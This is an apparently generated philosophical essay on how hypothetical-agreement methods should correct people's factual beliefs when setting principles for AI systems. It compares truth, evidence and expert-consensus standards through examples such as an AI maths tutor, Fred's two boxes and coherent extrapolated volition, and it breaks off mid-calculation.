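# Correcting beliefs to the truth or to the best available evidence when hypothetical agreement sets principles for AI systems

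## Hypothetical agreement and the correction of factual mistakes

Hypothetical agreement is a method in moral and political philosophy for justifying a rule by asking whether people would accept it under stated conditions. The method belongs to the social contract tradition of Thomas Hobbes, John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant, which John Rawls revived in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Some researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that people with different moral views need a fair way to choose the principles an AI system follows, because building in one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel considered three candidates, including hypothetical agreement. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025)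 argued that an AI system should approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach in an ideal negotiation, using as few resources as the situation allows.

Anyone who uses hypothetical agreement has to decide what the imagined people believe. Real people are wrong about many facts, and an agreement based on their errors seems like a poor foundation. A modest remedy is to correct their factual mistakes and leave their values alone. But a belief can be judged mistaken against the truth, the available evidence, or expert consensus, and these standards sometimes give different results.

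### How an imagined agreement can justify a rule

A hypothetical agreement needs a proposal, a set of parties and a test of acceptance. The proposal is the rule being judged, and each party is an imagined, corrected version of a real person. Theorists differ about what counts as acceptance. Some require every party to positively endorse the rule, while T. M. Scanlon requires only that no one could reasonably reject it. Levine and colleagues assume that parties accept terms that leave each of them better off, in expectation, than their best alternative.

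The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a general model in which the parties' choice gives real people a reason to comply only insofar as real people can share the parties' reasons. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind an actual person. You have not agreed to something just because a better informed version of you would have. Most contract theorists now accept this point but deny that it undermines their view, because they treat the imagined agreement as a way of finding out what reasons a person already has, not as a promise.

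A case in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) makes this easier to believe. A traveller is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander who shares no language with the traveller physically holds them back. The traveller protests, but would have consented or changed plans if they had known the bridge was unstable. This seems to matter to whether the bystander acted permissibly.

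Enoch also considered the objection that the danger alone justifies the restraint and the imagined consent adds nothing. One way to test this is to imagine that the traveller is a stunt performer who would cross in full knowledge of the risk. The danger is the same, yet the case for holding the traveller back is much weaker, so the traveller's own aims must have been part of the justification. Enoch ends up defending hypothetical consent in a qualified form. It can help to ensure that a person's treatment fits their own deep commitments, a concern that Enoch calls nonalienation, but it cannot give the person the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty.

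If hypothetical agreement has force because it rests on a person's own commitments, it loses that force when a theorist replaces those commitments with better ones. Correcting a factual mistake, such as a false belief about a bridge, seems to leave that force intact.

### Idealization and its two dimensions

Philosophers use the term *idealization* for the changes that turn a real person into a party to a hypothetical agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes it as treating people's beliefs, desires and values as if those people had good information and reasoned well. Almost everyone uses it. The alternative, which Gerald Gaus and Christopher Eberle call justificatory populism, takes people as they are. A single person could then block a sound rule out of confusion or obstinacy, and nobody could know whether a rule was justified before asking everyone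 it applies to.

Idealization can improve a person's reasoning or their information, and either can be at fault without the other. Someone may know that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol and that a cough syrup contains alcohol, but still take the two together because they fail to draw the conclusion. Someone else may reason faultlessly from false information, such as a misprinted label.

Hypothetical parties can be made too rational or too well informed. A perfectly rational party would have to keep an enormous number of beliefs consistent, which no human being could do in the time available, and a completely informed party would have powers that no human being has. Real people might also no longer recognise themselves in the parties. Suppose that perfectly informed and rational parties would hold no religious beliefs. They would take no interest in religious freedom, and their agreement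 would be useless to a society whose members disagree about religion and need rules for living together. Gaus therefore preferred a more moderate correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, his parties hold the beliefs that their real counterparts would be justified in holding after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning.

Other theorists change more than the parties' reasoning and information. Rawls counted only people who are willing to offer and keep fair terms of cooperation. He also placed his parties behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their own moral beliefs and their position in society. Gabriel applied the veil to AI and suggested that parties behind it would probably want safe systems and, more tentatively, opportunities for human control. The veil leaves open what the parties believe about the world, so a theorist still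 has to supply their views of how schools, economies or AI systems work.

*Minimal idealization*, the most restrained version, corrects factual errors and inconsistency but leaves values as they are. It is appealing for AI because a developer who corrected people's values would be doing what Gabriel warned against, whereas correcting their arithmetic, or their beliefs about side effects, would seem to impose much less.

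Facts and values are harder to separate than the definition suggests. *Subjective Reasons and Political Justification* points out that many people's values come from religious doctrines that make factual claims, and that at least some of those claims must be false because the doctrines contradict one another. Ordinary cases are easier. A parent who wants a child to take a supplement because it prevents colds will stop wanting this on learning that it does not, but will care just as much about the child's health. Minimal idealization can let such preferences change with the beliefs that support them, while holding fixed whatever the person cares about for its own sake. It is hard to say what would remain fixed for someone whose whole outlook rests on a disputed factual claim.

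Correcting people's factual mistakes also does not make them kinder. Gabriel considered whether an AI system should do what its user would want if rational and informed. He noted, following David Hume, that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly about means to ends while having any aim, including harming themselves or others. Minimal idealization has the same limit, so a theorist who wants to exclude malicious aims needs a further rule.

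Even where facts and values can be cleanly separated, the instruction to "correct the factual errors" doesn't specify whether to correct beliefs to the truth or to the best available evidence. A doctor might prescribe a drug that every trial to date has shown to be safe, but that turns out ten years later to damage the heart. The doctor's belief that the drug was safe was false, but the evidence supported it. Whether minimal idealization should have changed that belief depends on what the correction is supposed to achieve.

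### Truth, evidence and consensus

On the *truth standard*, parties believe what is true, whether or not anyone can now know it. The doctor's party would believe that the drug damages the heart. Levine and colleagues describe their ideal in these terms, as a negotiation among rational actors with perfect information and unlimited time. They do not suppose that anyone could hold such a negotiation, but treat it as a target that people can try to approximate with more practical methods, such as following a rule or simulating a bargain.

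Under the *evidence standard*, parties believe what the evidence supports, and no more firmly than it warrants. The standard must limit which evidence counts, since even a fact buried in an unopened archive is evidence of a sort. The natural limit is *reachable evidence*, which a real person could obtain and understand with reasonable effort. Gaus and Kevin Vallier similarly limit idealization by allowing parties only the beliefs that the real person could reach from their current starting point through sound reasoning and reasonable effort. Two people with different starting points may therefore have different corrected beliefs.

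On the *consensus standard*, parties believe what the relevant experts agree on. Rawls came close to this when he admitted the conclusions of science into public argument so long as they are not controversial. The doctoral dissertation *Scientific Facts in the Space of Public Reason* defends a stricter use of expert agreement, on which policy may disregard factual beliefs that contradict a consensus of the relevant experts in a mature science, even if those beliefs would survive the amount of reasoning that Gaus and Vallier ask for. The dissertation applies this mainly to vaccine policy amid widespread misinformation.

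The choice between the standards very often makes no difference. Suppose the engineers in Enoch's story inspected the bridge last week, agreed that it would not hold a person, and posted their report at the town hall. The bridge is unstable, the available evidence indicates that it is, and the experts agree, so each standard corrects the traveller's belief in the same way.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to let lorries use a larger bridge. In their latest joint assessment, from the previous autumn, the engineers concluded that the bridge is strong enough. Strain gauges have since produced odd readings, which the town has published with an explanation that a patient reader can follow. Read fairly, the published evidence supports a one in five chance of collapse. In fact the steel has a hidden flaw, and the bridge will fall. Under the truth standard, the parties are certain that the bridge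 will collapse and refuse to let lorries cross. Under the consensus standard, they are confident that it will hold and agree to open it to lorries. Under the evidence standard, they are unsure whether it will hold.

What an unsure party accepts depends on how sure it is and how much is at stake. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so the party's credence in a collapse is 0.2. The usual way to combine credences with values is to calculate an *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the credence that it will happen, then adding up the results. To use invented numbers, suppose a party values the convenience of an open bridge at 10, a collapse at −100, and keeping the lorries off at 0.

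Open the bridge to lorries: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = −12

Keep the lorries off: 0

The party refuses. With the same values and a credence of 0.05, the expected value of opening the bridge would be 4.5, and the party would agree to it. The party's answer changes at a credence of 1/11. A correction can therefore still produce the wrong agreement if it gets the direction of a belief right but its strength wrong.

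The evidence standard and the truth standard give the same verdict here only by coincidence. If the steel had been sound and the gauges faulty, a party who knew the truth would have opened the bridge, but a party relying on the same published readings would still have refused.

In the proposal by Levine and colleagues, by contrast, the ideal negotiators have perfect information, and the uncertainty lies with the AI system that stands in for them. The system picks the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the cost of using that method, and the calculation allows for its uncertainty about how much each person would gain. The system thus tries to estimate what fully informed people would agree to. Whether those people are the right ones to imitate is a separate question.

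### An AI tutor and the full solution

An invented case is closer to the principles that AI developers have to write. A school is about to introduce an AI tutor for mathematics homework and must decide what the tutor should do when a pupil asks for the complete solution to a problem. The school is considering three principles: give full solutions on request, never give them, or give hints first and the full solution only if the pupil is still stuck.

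Pupils, parents and teachers all want the pupils to learn. They also care, to different degrees, about free evenings, independence and the misery of being stuck. They differ more sharply in their factual beliefs than in these values. Some think that a pupil who studies a complete solution learns how the steps fit together and can then solve the next problem alone. Others think that a pupil who can get the answer at any time stops trying. Nobody in the example knows which effect is stronger, and the people who disagree about the tutor might agree at once if they did.

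Existing guidance for AI systems appeals to something like a corrected judgment in cases of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". It notes that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and that the situation is different if the person has expressed a desire to improve. This test accounts for differences in what people want, but a pupil who wants to improve, and who reflects on whether to rely on the tutor for full solutions, must still draw on some belief about how full solutions affect learning.

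The three standards give the parties different beliefs. A party corrected to the truth knows whether full solutions help or harm. A party corrected to the best available evidence has a credence between certainty that they help and certainty that they harm, perhaps a different one for each age group or subject. A party that defers to experts has a clear belief only if education researchers agree.

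How much the choice of standard matters therefore depends partly on how much people don't know. Real choosers have to act without knowing the effect on learning, and it is doubtful whether parties who know it can tell them how to act without that knowledge. When experts disagree, the consensus standard gives no answer, although this is when parents and teachers most want one. Someone (the developer, the school or the tutor itself) also has to judge what is true or what the studies show, and so decide what the corrected pupil would believe. A parent who interprets the same studies differently would then be living under a rule that, according to someone else, the parent would have accepted.

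## The case for correcting beliefs to the truth

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a person who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that they believe is gin. He asked whether they have a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams saw some case for saying yes, because if the person does drink it, their desire for gin and their belief about the bottle explain why, as reasons ordinarily explain actions. But he answered no, because the person only thinks that they have a reason. On his view, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. The wish to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking it will not satisfy the wish for gin.

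Williams did not say what evidence the drinker had, and the answer does not seem to depend on it. A careless drinker might have ignored the smell. A careful one might have a heavy cold and a sealed bottle with the right label from a reputable shop. We would criticise only the careless drinker, but the petrol is just as bad for the careful one. Both want gin, not something that the evidence merely suggests is gin. If a theorist corrected the careful drinker's beliefs only to the evidence the drinker had, the drinker would still accept the petrol. The basic argument for the truth standard is that people want things from the world and rely on their beliefs to get them.

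Williams extended the point from false beliefs to ignorance. He held that someone can have a reason to act without knowing the fact that gives them the reason, but only if the fact's relevance to their actions is "fairly close and immediate". For example, you have a reason to open the door if the friend you are looking for is in the next room. But suppose a stranger in another city would introduce you to someone who would years later offer you a wonderful job. It is strained to say that you have a reason to catch the next train there, and Williams would say only that you would have a reason if you knew.

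Most contract theorists now hold that hypothetical agreement is a way of finding out what reasons people already have. If those reasons depend on the facts, as the petrol case suggests, then a party who stands in for a real person should presumably know the facts.

### What full-information theories let a person know

Several philosophers have based theories of value on an imagined person with better information. Roderick Firth gave this person the most knowledge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), he defended the view that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. Firth left out moral facts to avoid circularity, since the observer's approval is supposed to explain what makes an action right. The observer is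 more like a judge than a party to an agreement, because it isn't a corrected version of any particular person.

Later writers imagined the person whose good was in question having the information. On these *full-information theories*, what is good for you is roughly what you would want if you were fully informed. Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), requires less than full information. The person reflects vividly and repeatedly on the information available to them, which means the accepted science of their day and whatever publicly accessible evidence supports.

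Don Loeb objected that such a limit would make a person's good implausibly relative to the science of their time, according to *Against utilitarianism*, a review of the debate by the writer Gwern. Suppose two people take the same remedy, one a year before chemists discover that it damages the liver and the other a year after. If a person's good depends on what they would want given the science of their day, the remedy might be good for the first person and bad for the second, though it harms both livers in the same way. It seems better to say that it was bad for both and that only the second could have known.

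Peter Railton's theory gives that answer. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagined giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about A's body, mind, circumstances and history and the relevant laws of nature. This turns A into A+. Railton then asked what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. Full information need not mean certainty. Railton noted that someone who knew all the relevant physics might still assign only a probability to a given rate of decay in a uranium sample.

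Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make things worse, while clear fluids would help quickly. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Whether Tad knew about dehydration or was just lucky, Tad recovers because what Tad wanted matched what Tad needed. Railton pointed out that merely believing there is a match would not explain the recovery, since Lonnie could be convinced that milk was the right thing and would stay just as listless.

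Michael Smith built on Williams's conditions in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as Hills recounts in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*. Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all relevant true beliefs, and deliberates correctly. Because Smith requires only the relevant true beliefs, he demands much less than Firth does.

All these theories are about what is right, what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, rather than what a group would agree to. Someone could consistently hold that the truth determines what is good for people and that fair terms between them should depend on what they were in a position to know. The theories can still seem to apply to agreement, because a party who accepts a principle on your behalf should know how it would affect you.

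### Fred's two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the same idea into the discussion of AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what people should have an extremely powerful AI system do, supposing they could make it do anything. He began with a small case. There are two boxes, and exactly one contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. You know that it is in box B, and you want to help. You could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand over box B, secretly move the diamond, or let Fred learn a lesson about guessing. What seems wrong is to hand over box A and see no problem because Fred got what he asked for. Yudkowsky gave four ways of saying what the problem is:

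1. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
2. Fred will predictably look back and wish that he had chosen box B, whereas if he gets box B he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose box A only because he guessed that this was the one.
4. If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

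Some of these complaints can hold without the others. Suppose Fred never opens his box, but keeps it on a shelf as a treasure and dies content. He is never disappointed and never regrets his choice, but he did not get what he wanted, and he would have chosen differently if he had known. So the complaints about disappointment and regret depend on Fred finding out, while the other two depend only on where the diamond is. The complaint about what Fred wanted rests on Williams's distinction between wanting gin and wanting what is in the bottle. The complaint about what Fred would have chosen is the truth standard applied to a single fact.

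None of the four complaints is about Fred's evidence. If a previous owner had written "diamond" on box A, Fred's choice would have been sensible, but all four would still apply.

Fred's case gives the truth standard less support than it seems to, because you know where the diamond is and Fred merely lacks your evidence. If nobody knew and you gave Fred the box he asked for, he would still miss out on the diamond, but it would be hard to say that you had let him down. The truth standard seems right about what would be best for Fred, but it is less clear whether it also settles how someone else should treat him.

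A 2005 remark by Enoch, which a reader quotes in a comment on Gwern's review, helps to explain why correcting factual beliefs seems so natural. We make sure that a watch has good batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and new batteries could not make the watch more accurate. Enoch was objecting to philosophers who idealize people's responses but deny that those responses track any independent truth about value. Minimal idealization avoids this objection, at least for facts, because the diamond is in box B whatever Fred thinks. The comparison also favours the truth standard, since we want a watch to show the right time.

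### "Knew more" and distance

Yudkowsky used the term *volition* for the choice Fred would make with better information, to distinguish it from his actual decision. He then proposed that a powerful AI system should begin by working out the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind. He summarized this as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together, so far as the resulting wishes agree.

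Fred's boxes illustrate the "knew more" part. The other parts go beyond minimal idealization. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve. His real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred faded. Unlike correcting his beliefs about the boxes, reducing his hatred changes what he cares about.

Even when only the beliefs change, the corrected person may be hard to recognise. Yudkowsky calls this *distance*, a measure of how difficult it would be to explain your extrapolated wish to your present self and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, as with wanting box B, you would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer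 who has never heard of an AI system and is asked how to write the code of one. Fred would need years of teaching, and the program he wrote would depend on how he was taught. Even so, the uneducated Fred plainly would not want an AI system that filled the solar system with paperclips.

Yudkowsky thought that human helpers should extrapolate only a short distance from a person's current wishes, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If the person has heard the helper's argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to them. He allowed an AI system to extrapolate further, but suggested that a distant wish should count more against an action than for one. Later in the same essay, he treated his rules for how much influence such wishes should have as only something people might want to add afterwards.

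A limit on distance restricts how far the hypothetical party may be from the real person, not how far the party may go beyond the evidence. Fred would agree at once on seeing where the diamond is, even if nobody could have found out before the choice. A result in statistics might be available in any library and still take Fred years to follow. A theorist who worries that omniscient parties would be strangers to us can therefore limit distance and keep the truth standard, but this doesn't address the worry that nobody could have known the truth.

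### From the truth to "everything the AI knew"

A later account of the proposal appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a theory of value on which what is right depends on what an idealized version of you would want "if it knew all the facts". It then uses a different standard for what the AI system should do, with the condition that "We knew everything the AI knew".

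In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. In another version, there is orange juice, but it is poisonous. If you know this, you bring something else. If you don't know about the poison, your friend would still ask for the juice if they knew only what you know, but not if they knew all the facts.

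Read strictly, the word "knew" still guarantees truth, because nobody can know something false. The parties would have the part of the truth that the AI system had discovered. But a system cannot reliably separate what it knows from what it is confidently wrong about, so in practice the corrected people would get its beliefs. Yudkowsky described the procedure in much this way in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013). The AI system models how a person makes decisions, separates the person's basic values from their factual beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. A person about to drink bleach in the belief that it is water would then choose water, since the system knows what is in the glass, but if the system were wrong about the glass, the corrected person would be wrong too.

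The 2004 essay already took this approach. Its AI system would combine what it knew about Fred's mind with its other knowledge, such as which box held the diamond. The AI system is always right in the essay's examples, so they don't show how its information could differ from the truth.

It does show in the case of the school's AI tutor. On the truth standard, the parties know whether full solutions help pupils learn. If they instead know only what the AI system has worked out, and the system has a credence of 0.7 that full solutions help, their credence is also 0.7. This is close to an evidence standard, except that the evidence belongs to the AI system, and pupils and parents may be unable to obtain or understand it.

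### Whether one mind could hold all the facts

Critics have doubted that anyone could be fully informed. Loeb argued that learning enough would take lifetimes. J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on how someone presents them. A smoker may react differently to a table of death rates than to a photograph of a diseased lung. The table and the photograph are both accurate, so it is not obvious which reaction counts as the fully informed one.

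In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that the whole approach is unworkable. He claimed that nobody can judge certain lives without having lived them, so an informed person would have to live every life they might choose. If they did so one after another, the earlier lives would affect the later ones. Someone who has already been a famous explorer cannot find out what it is like to be a contented villager who has never left home. They might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the person remembering would have an outlook that belonged to none of the lives. As Muehlhauser and Williamson recount, Sobel also worried that the process might drive the person mad, or that someone used to so much knowledge and experience might decide that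 their ordinary self would be better off dead.

According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati doubted that the judgments of our fully informed selves have any authority over us, partly because we may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with our present motives. Beaulieu replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives, so the informed self would take them into account.

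Railton had suggested a way to make A+ less mysterious. We can often say how one new fact would change what someone wants. Lonnie, for instance, would stop wanting to choose the milk if he learned what it would do to him. A large change in belief can be a series of small ones, so we might be able to work out what A+ would want by making many judgments of this kind. Railton admitted that this works only if the order in which the person learns the facts doesn't affect what they end up wanting, and he called that a big "if".

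Other replies question how much the informed judge has to do. According to Gwern's review, Anton Tupa doubted that you must know what a life is like from the inside to evaluate it, and Stephen Campbell argued that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Gwern thought that Sobel's argument depends on requiring the judge never to make a mistake. That complaint seems fair if the judge is meant to find out what is good for someone. It is less convincing if the judge's verdict is supposed to define what is good for them, because then there is no separate fact for a rough verdict to approximate.

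The objection matters less for most principles than for whole lives. Parties deciding what a maths tutor should do need to know how full solutions affect learning, and anything else that would change their answer, but they don't need to know what it is like to live every possible life. We could therefore correct a party's beliefs until no further truths would change what the party accepts. Stopping earlier would be a mistake, because a little information can make things worse. If Lonnie learned only that milk is mostly water, which a dehydrated person needs, Lonnie would want milk even more.

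For the tutor, this process would probably end fairly soon. It is doubtful that it would end for coherent extrapolated volition, which is meant to decide what a superintelligent system does with the future. Muehlhauser and Williamson considered simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain, so that no single mind would have to live every life. But none of the versions would have all the experience needed to compare the options, and Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that this might be fatal if the result were meant to define what is valuable for the person.

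### What an informed adviser would want for an ignorant person

Another objection is that omniscient parties, even if they are possible, may be of no use. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person wouldn't want to look it up, because they would already know. Similarly, parties who knew how full solutions affect learning would see no point in a principle telling the school to run a trial first. Omniscient parties seem to have no need for principles about when to investigate and when to be careful, which real people badly need.

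Railton's theory can meet this objection because it concerns what A+ would want for A. In a footnote, Railton says that A+ presumably wants no more information for themselves, since there is none left to get, but might still want more for A. The informed filmgoer would want the ignorant one to check the times. Railton concedes that becoming A+ changes a person, and that A+ may be unable to set their new desires aside when thinking about A. He compares this to how measuring something can disturb it.

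The reply only partly succeeds. The informed filmgoer also knows that the film starts at 7.40, and the ignorant one could turn up then without checking. If A+ can want A to do that, it is better than checking, which takes time. A+ therefore has a reason to recommend checking only if it cannot recommend the lucky guess. That limit is more plausible for habits than for single acts, because over a lifetime of going to the cinema, looking up the times is a far better rule than always turning up at 7.40.

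Principles for AI systems are mostly of this general kind, which helps the truth standard. An informed party might well want schools to test new teaching software as a regular practice. But if the party were considering only this school and knew that full solutions would harm its pupils, it would want the school to rule them out now and would regard a trial as a wasted term. The school's real position, in which it does not know but could find out, would not affect the agreement. Caution raises the same difficulty, most sharply in the Miners case, where the sensible choice under ignorance is one that a fully informed party would always reject.

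### Verdicts that nobody can check

Even if omniscient parties would reach a useful agreement, we are not omniscient and cannot ask them what it is. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord raised the same objection to appeals to ideal observers. We cannot take up such an observer's position, and he doubted that we can predict the observer's reactions, because they might depend on subtle and distant effects that we know nothing about. He added that people will disagree about what the observer would say in exactly the way they disagree about the actual effects, so the observer gives them no common standard for coordinating what they do.

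Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replied that such theories are accounts of what makes an action right, and need not include a method for deciding what to do. Cynthia Stark had made the point about Firth, who never recommended that people imitate the ideal observer when reasoning about particular situations. We can also predict someone's reactions without occupying their point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. Kawall also thought it very unlikely that an ideal observer's view of a white lie would depend on something like the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. We cannot be certain that it wouldn't, but hardly anyone now thinks that knowledge requires certainty.

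This shows that a standard can be correct even though nobody can be sure of having met it. A navigator aims for the harbour's actual position, even with only a chart to go by. But Kawall's optimism depends on ordinary cases, such as torture, in which people already have the facts that matter. He accepted that in some complex cases we will lack crucial knowledge and get the answer wrong. The tutor is one of these cases, and Sayre-McCord's remark about coordination applies to it. A parent who thinks full solutions are helpful will expect omniscient parties to allow them, and a parent who thinks they are harmful will expect the opposite. The truth standard implies that at least one of them is mistaken, but the school cannot use it to find out which.

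Yudkowsky, in his comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, argued that an unreachable standard can still be useful in practice. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by searching all possible continuations. No computer can do this, but the definition gives programmers a target to approximate. Hypothetical agreement is harder to approximate because nobody ever observes what corrected people would have agreed to, whereas a chess program's wins and losses can be observed. The factual part is easier to check. Pupils' later results may show whether the parties should have believed that full solutions help, though they cannot show what the parties would have done with that belief.

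People who check a verdict before acting on it may wrongly reject it because they judge it with uncorrected beliefs. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a system to work out their extrapolated volition and look at the answer first. They are appalled that the future it describes contains no glorious deaths in battle, and are tempted to override it. If they had resolved not to look, they would have had no protection against a fault in the system. As a compromise, Arbital suggests letting one person see the result and answer only yes or no. That person would still have uncorrected beliefs. For example, a teacher who was sure that full solutions are harmful, when asked to approve a verdict in favour of them, could easily conclude that the system was broken.

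## The case for correcting beliefs only to evidence people can reach

Suppose the verdict in favour of full solutions is correct, and the school adopts it despite the teacher's protests. The school can tell the teacher that anyone who knew the truth would agree. But if nobody can show the teacher that the verdict is correct, the teacher has no more reason to go along with the rule than with an order given without reasons.

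Theorists of *public reason* object to governing people in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they start from the idea that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority. They conclude that people may impose a rule on one another only if they can justify it by ideas or arguments that each person accepts "at some level of idealization". Gaus and Vallier set that level fairly low. Under their *moderate idealization*, a reason can help to justify a rule to you only if you could come to see it yourself. The evidence standard applies this view to factual beliefs.

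*Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in The Order of Public Reason* (Baccarini 2013) explains that Gaus's main argument begins with blame. When someone breaks a moral rule, other people resent it, and the person may feel guilty. These reactions are appropriate only if the person had sufficient reason to follow the rule, and Gaus holds that people have only the reasons they could find by reasoning respectably well. Blaming someone for ignoring a fact they could not have discovered is therefore a mistake.

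A case from Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) makes this plausible. In 1954 a doctor treats a premature baby's breathing trouble with a high concentration of oxygen, which badly damages the baby's eyes. If nobody had yet discovered this effect, it would be unfair to blame the doctor, even though there was a very good reason to use less oxygen. Tyndal's *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities* distinguishes the reasons there are from the reasons a person has. A defender of the evidence standard can use this distinction to answer the petrol case by saying that there is a decisive reason not to drink from the sealed gin bottle, but the careful drinker does not have it.

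In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) accepts that what morality requires can change over time. On his account, people in a society have a moral duty to do something at a given time only if an actual social rule requires it and everyone could endorse that rule at that time. Loeb's objection to Brandt does not seem to apply to this view. The remedy that damages the liver was bad for people all along, but it became fair to demand that pharmacists stop selling it only when they could find out about the damage.

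The argument from blame applies only indirectly to an AI tutor that withholds a solution, because the tutor isn't blaming anyone. The argument applies more directly to the school, which imposes the tutor's rules on pupils and may expect parents to support those rules at home.

### Three bodies of evidence

The evidence a person could reach is more than they have but less than their whole community holds. In one of Tyndal's cases, Susan cannot decide between two houses and buys house A on a coin toss. House A has mould, which any licensed inspector would have found, but Susan did not hire one. The evidence she has is her own list of pros and cons, but she could have found out about the mould, since American house buyers routinely hire inspectors.

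In another version, Susan hires an inspector, who finds nothing wrong. But chemicals that a nearby laundry spilled years ago have corroded the water pipe. An environmental database records the spill, and the neighbours could have told her about its effects. The community holds this evidence, but an ordinary buyer would not know to look for it. If nobody had ever noticed the spill, Susan's party would learn about the pipe only under the truth standard.

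If parties had only the evidence that their real counterparts already have, people could avoid inconvenient reasons by not looking for evidence. A landlord who never opened the tenants' letters would have no reason to mend the boiler. The community's evidence is too broad a standard, because it may be spread among so many people that none of them could put it together. If each maths teacher in a country knows how one class did when given full solutions, the teachers collectively have strong evidence about the effect, but no single teacher has grounds for a firm opinion.

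### Gaus's test

Gaus gave a test for whether a person has a sufficient reason in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). According to Tyndal, it has three parts:

1. The person must be able to arrive at the reason by following the rules of good reasoning.
2. No other reason that is about equally accessible may defeat it. For example, learning that your thermometer is broken defeats your reason for thinking that you have a fever.
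3. A "respectable amount" of good reasoning by the person would lead them to conclude that the reason is undefeated.

The search for defeaters needs a limit because a defeater can have a defeater of its own, and the search might never end. Baccarini reports that Gaus set the limit at the reasoning of a normal conscientious person. Gaus admitted that judgments about whether someone has reasoned enough are "often vague and always contextual".

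Gaus applied the test to a variation on J. S. Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge, in which the bridge only looks unsafe. A walker sees its condition, reasons soundly that it might give way, and finds nothing to suggest otherwise. The walker has no reason to cross. If the walker is instead a civil engineer who has just completed a study showing that the bridge is much safer than it looks, the study defeats the evidence from the bridge's appearance, and the engineer does have a reason to cross. On the truth standard, both would have the same reason to cross, because the bridge is equally safe for both.

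If the engineer pins a summary of the study to the handrail, other walkers can have the reason too, without repeating the calculations. Gaus used this kind of sharing to argue that his limit is not very restrictive. He invited readers to think of all the reasons a person has after "twenty minutes on WebMD", a medical information website. According to Baccarini, though, Gaus held that experts' conclusions give you reasons only if you have reason to trust the experts.

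### The cost of finding out

Vallier is more explicit about information. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Politics and Public Faith*, a review of his 2014 book, his parties have information relevant to their projects and goals, subject to the costs of collecting and processing it. Erraticus' *Trust in an Age of Reactionaries and Revolutionaries* (2021) quotes a later book in which Vallier adds that parties respond to whatever "we would hold them responsible for ignoring". Erraticus gives the example of Kentucky, where Obamacare was deeply unpopular but people liked Kynect, the same policy under a local name. Anyone who opposed one and supported the other could have found the mistake in a few minutes, so the party representing them in the hypothetical agreement would surely know.

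Decision theory offers a way to weigh such downsides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent is 60% confident that full solutions help pupils learn. The parent values allowing full solutions at 10 if they help and −10 if they harm, and values giving hints first at 0 either way.

Allow full solutions without finding out: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

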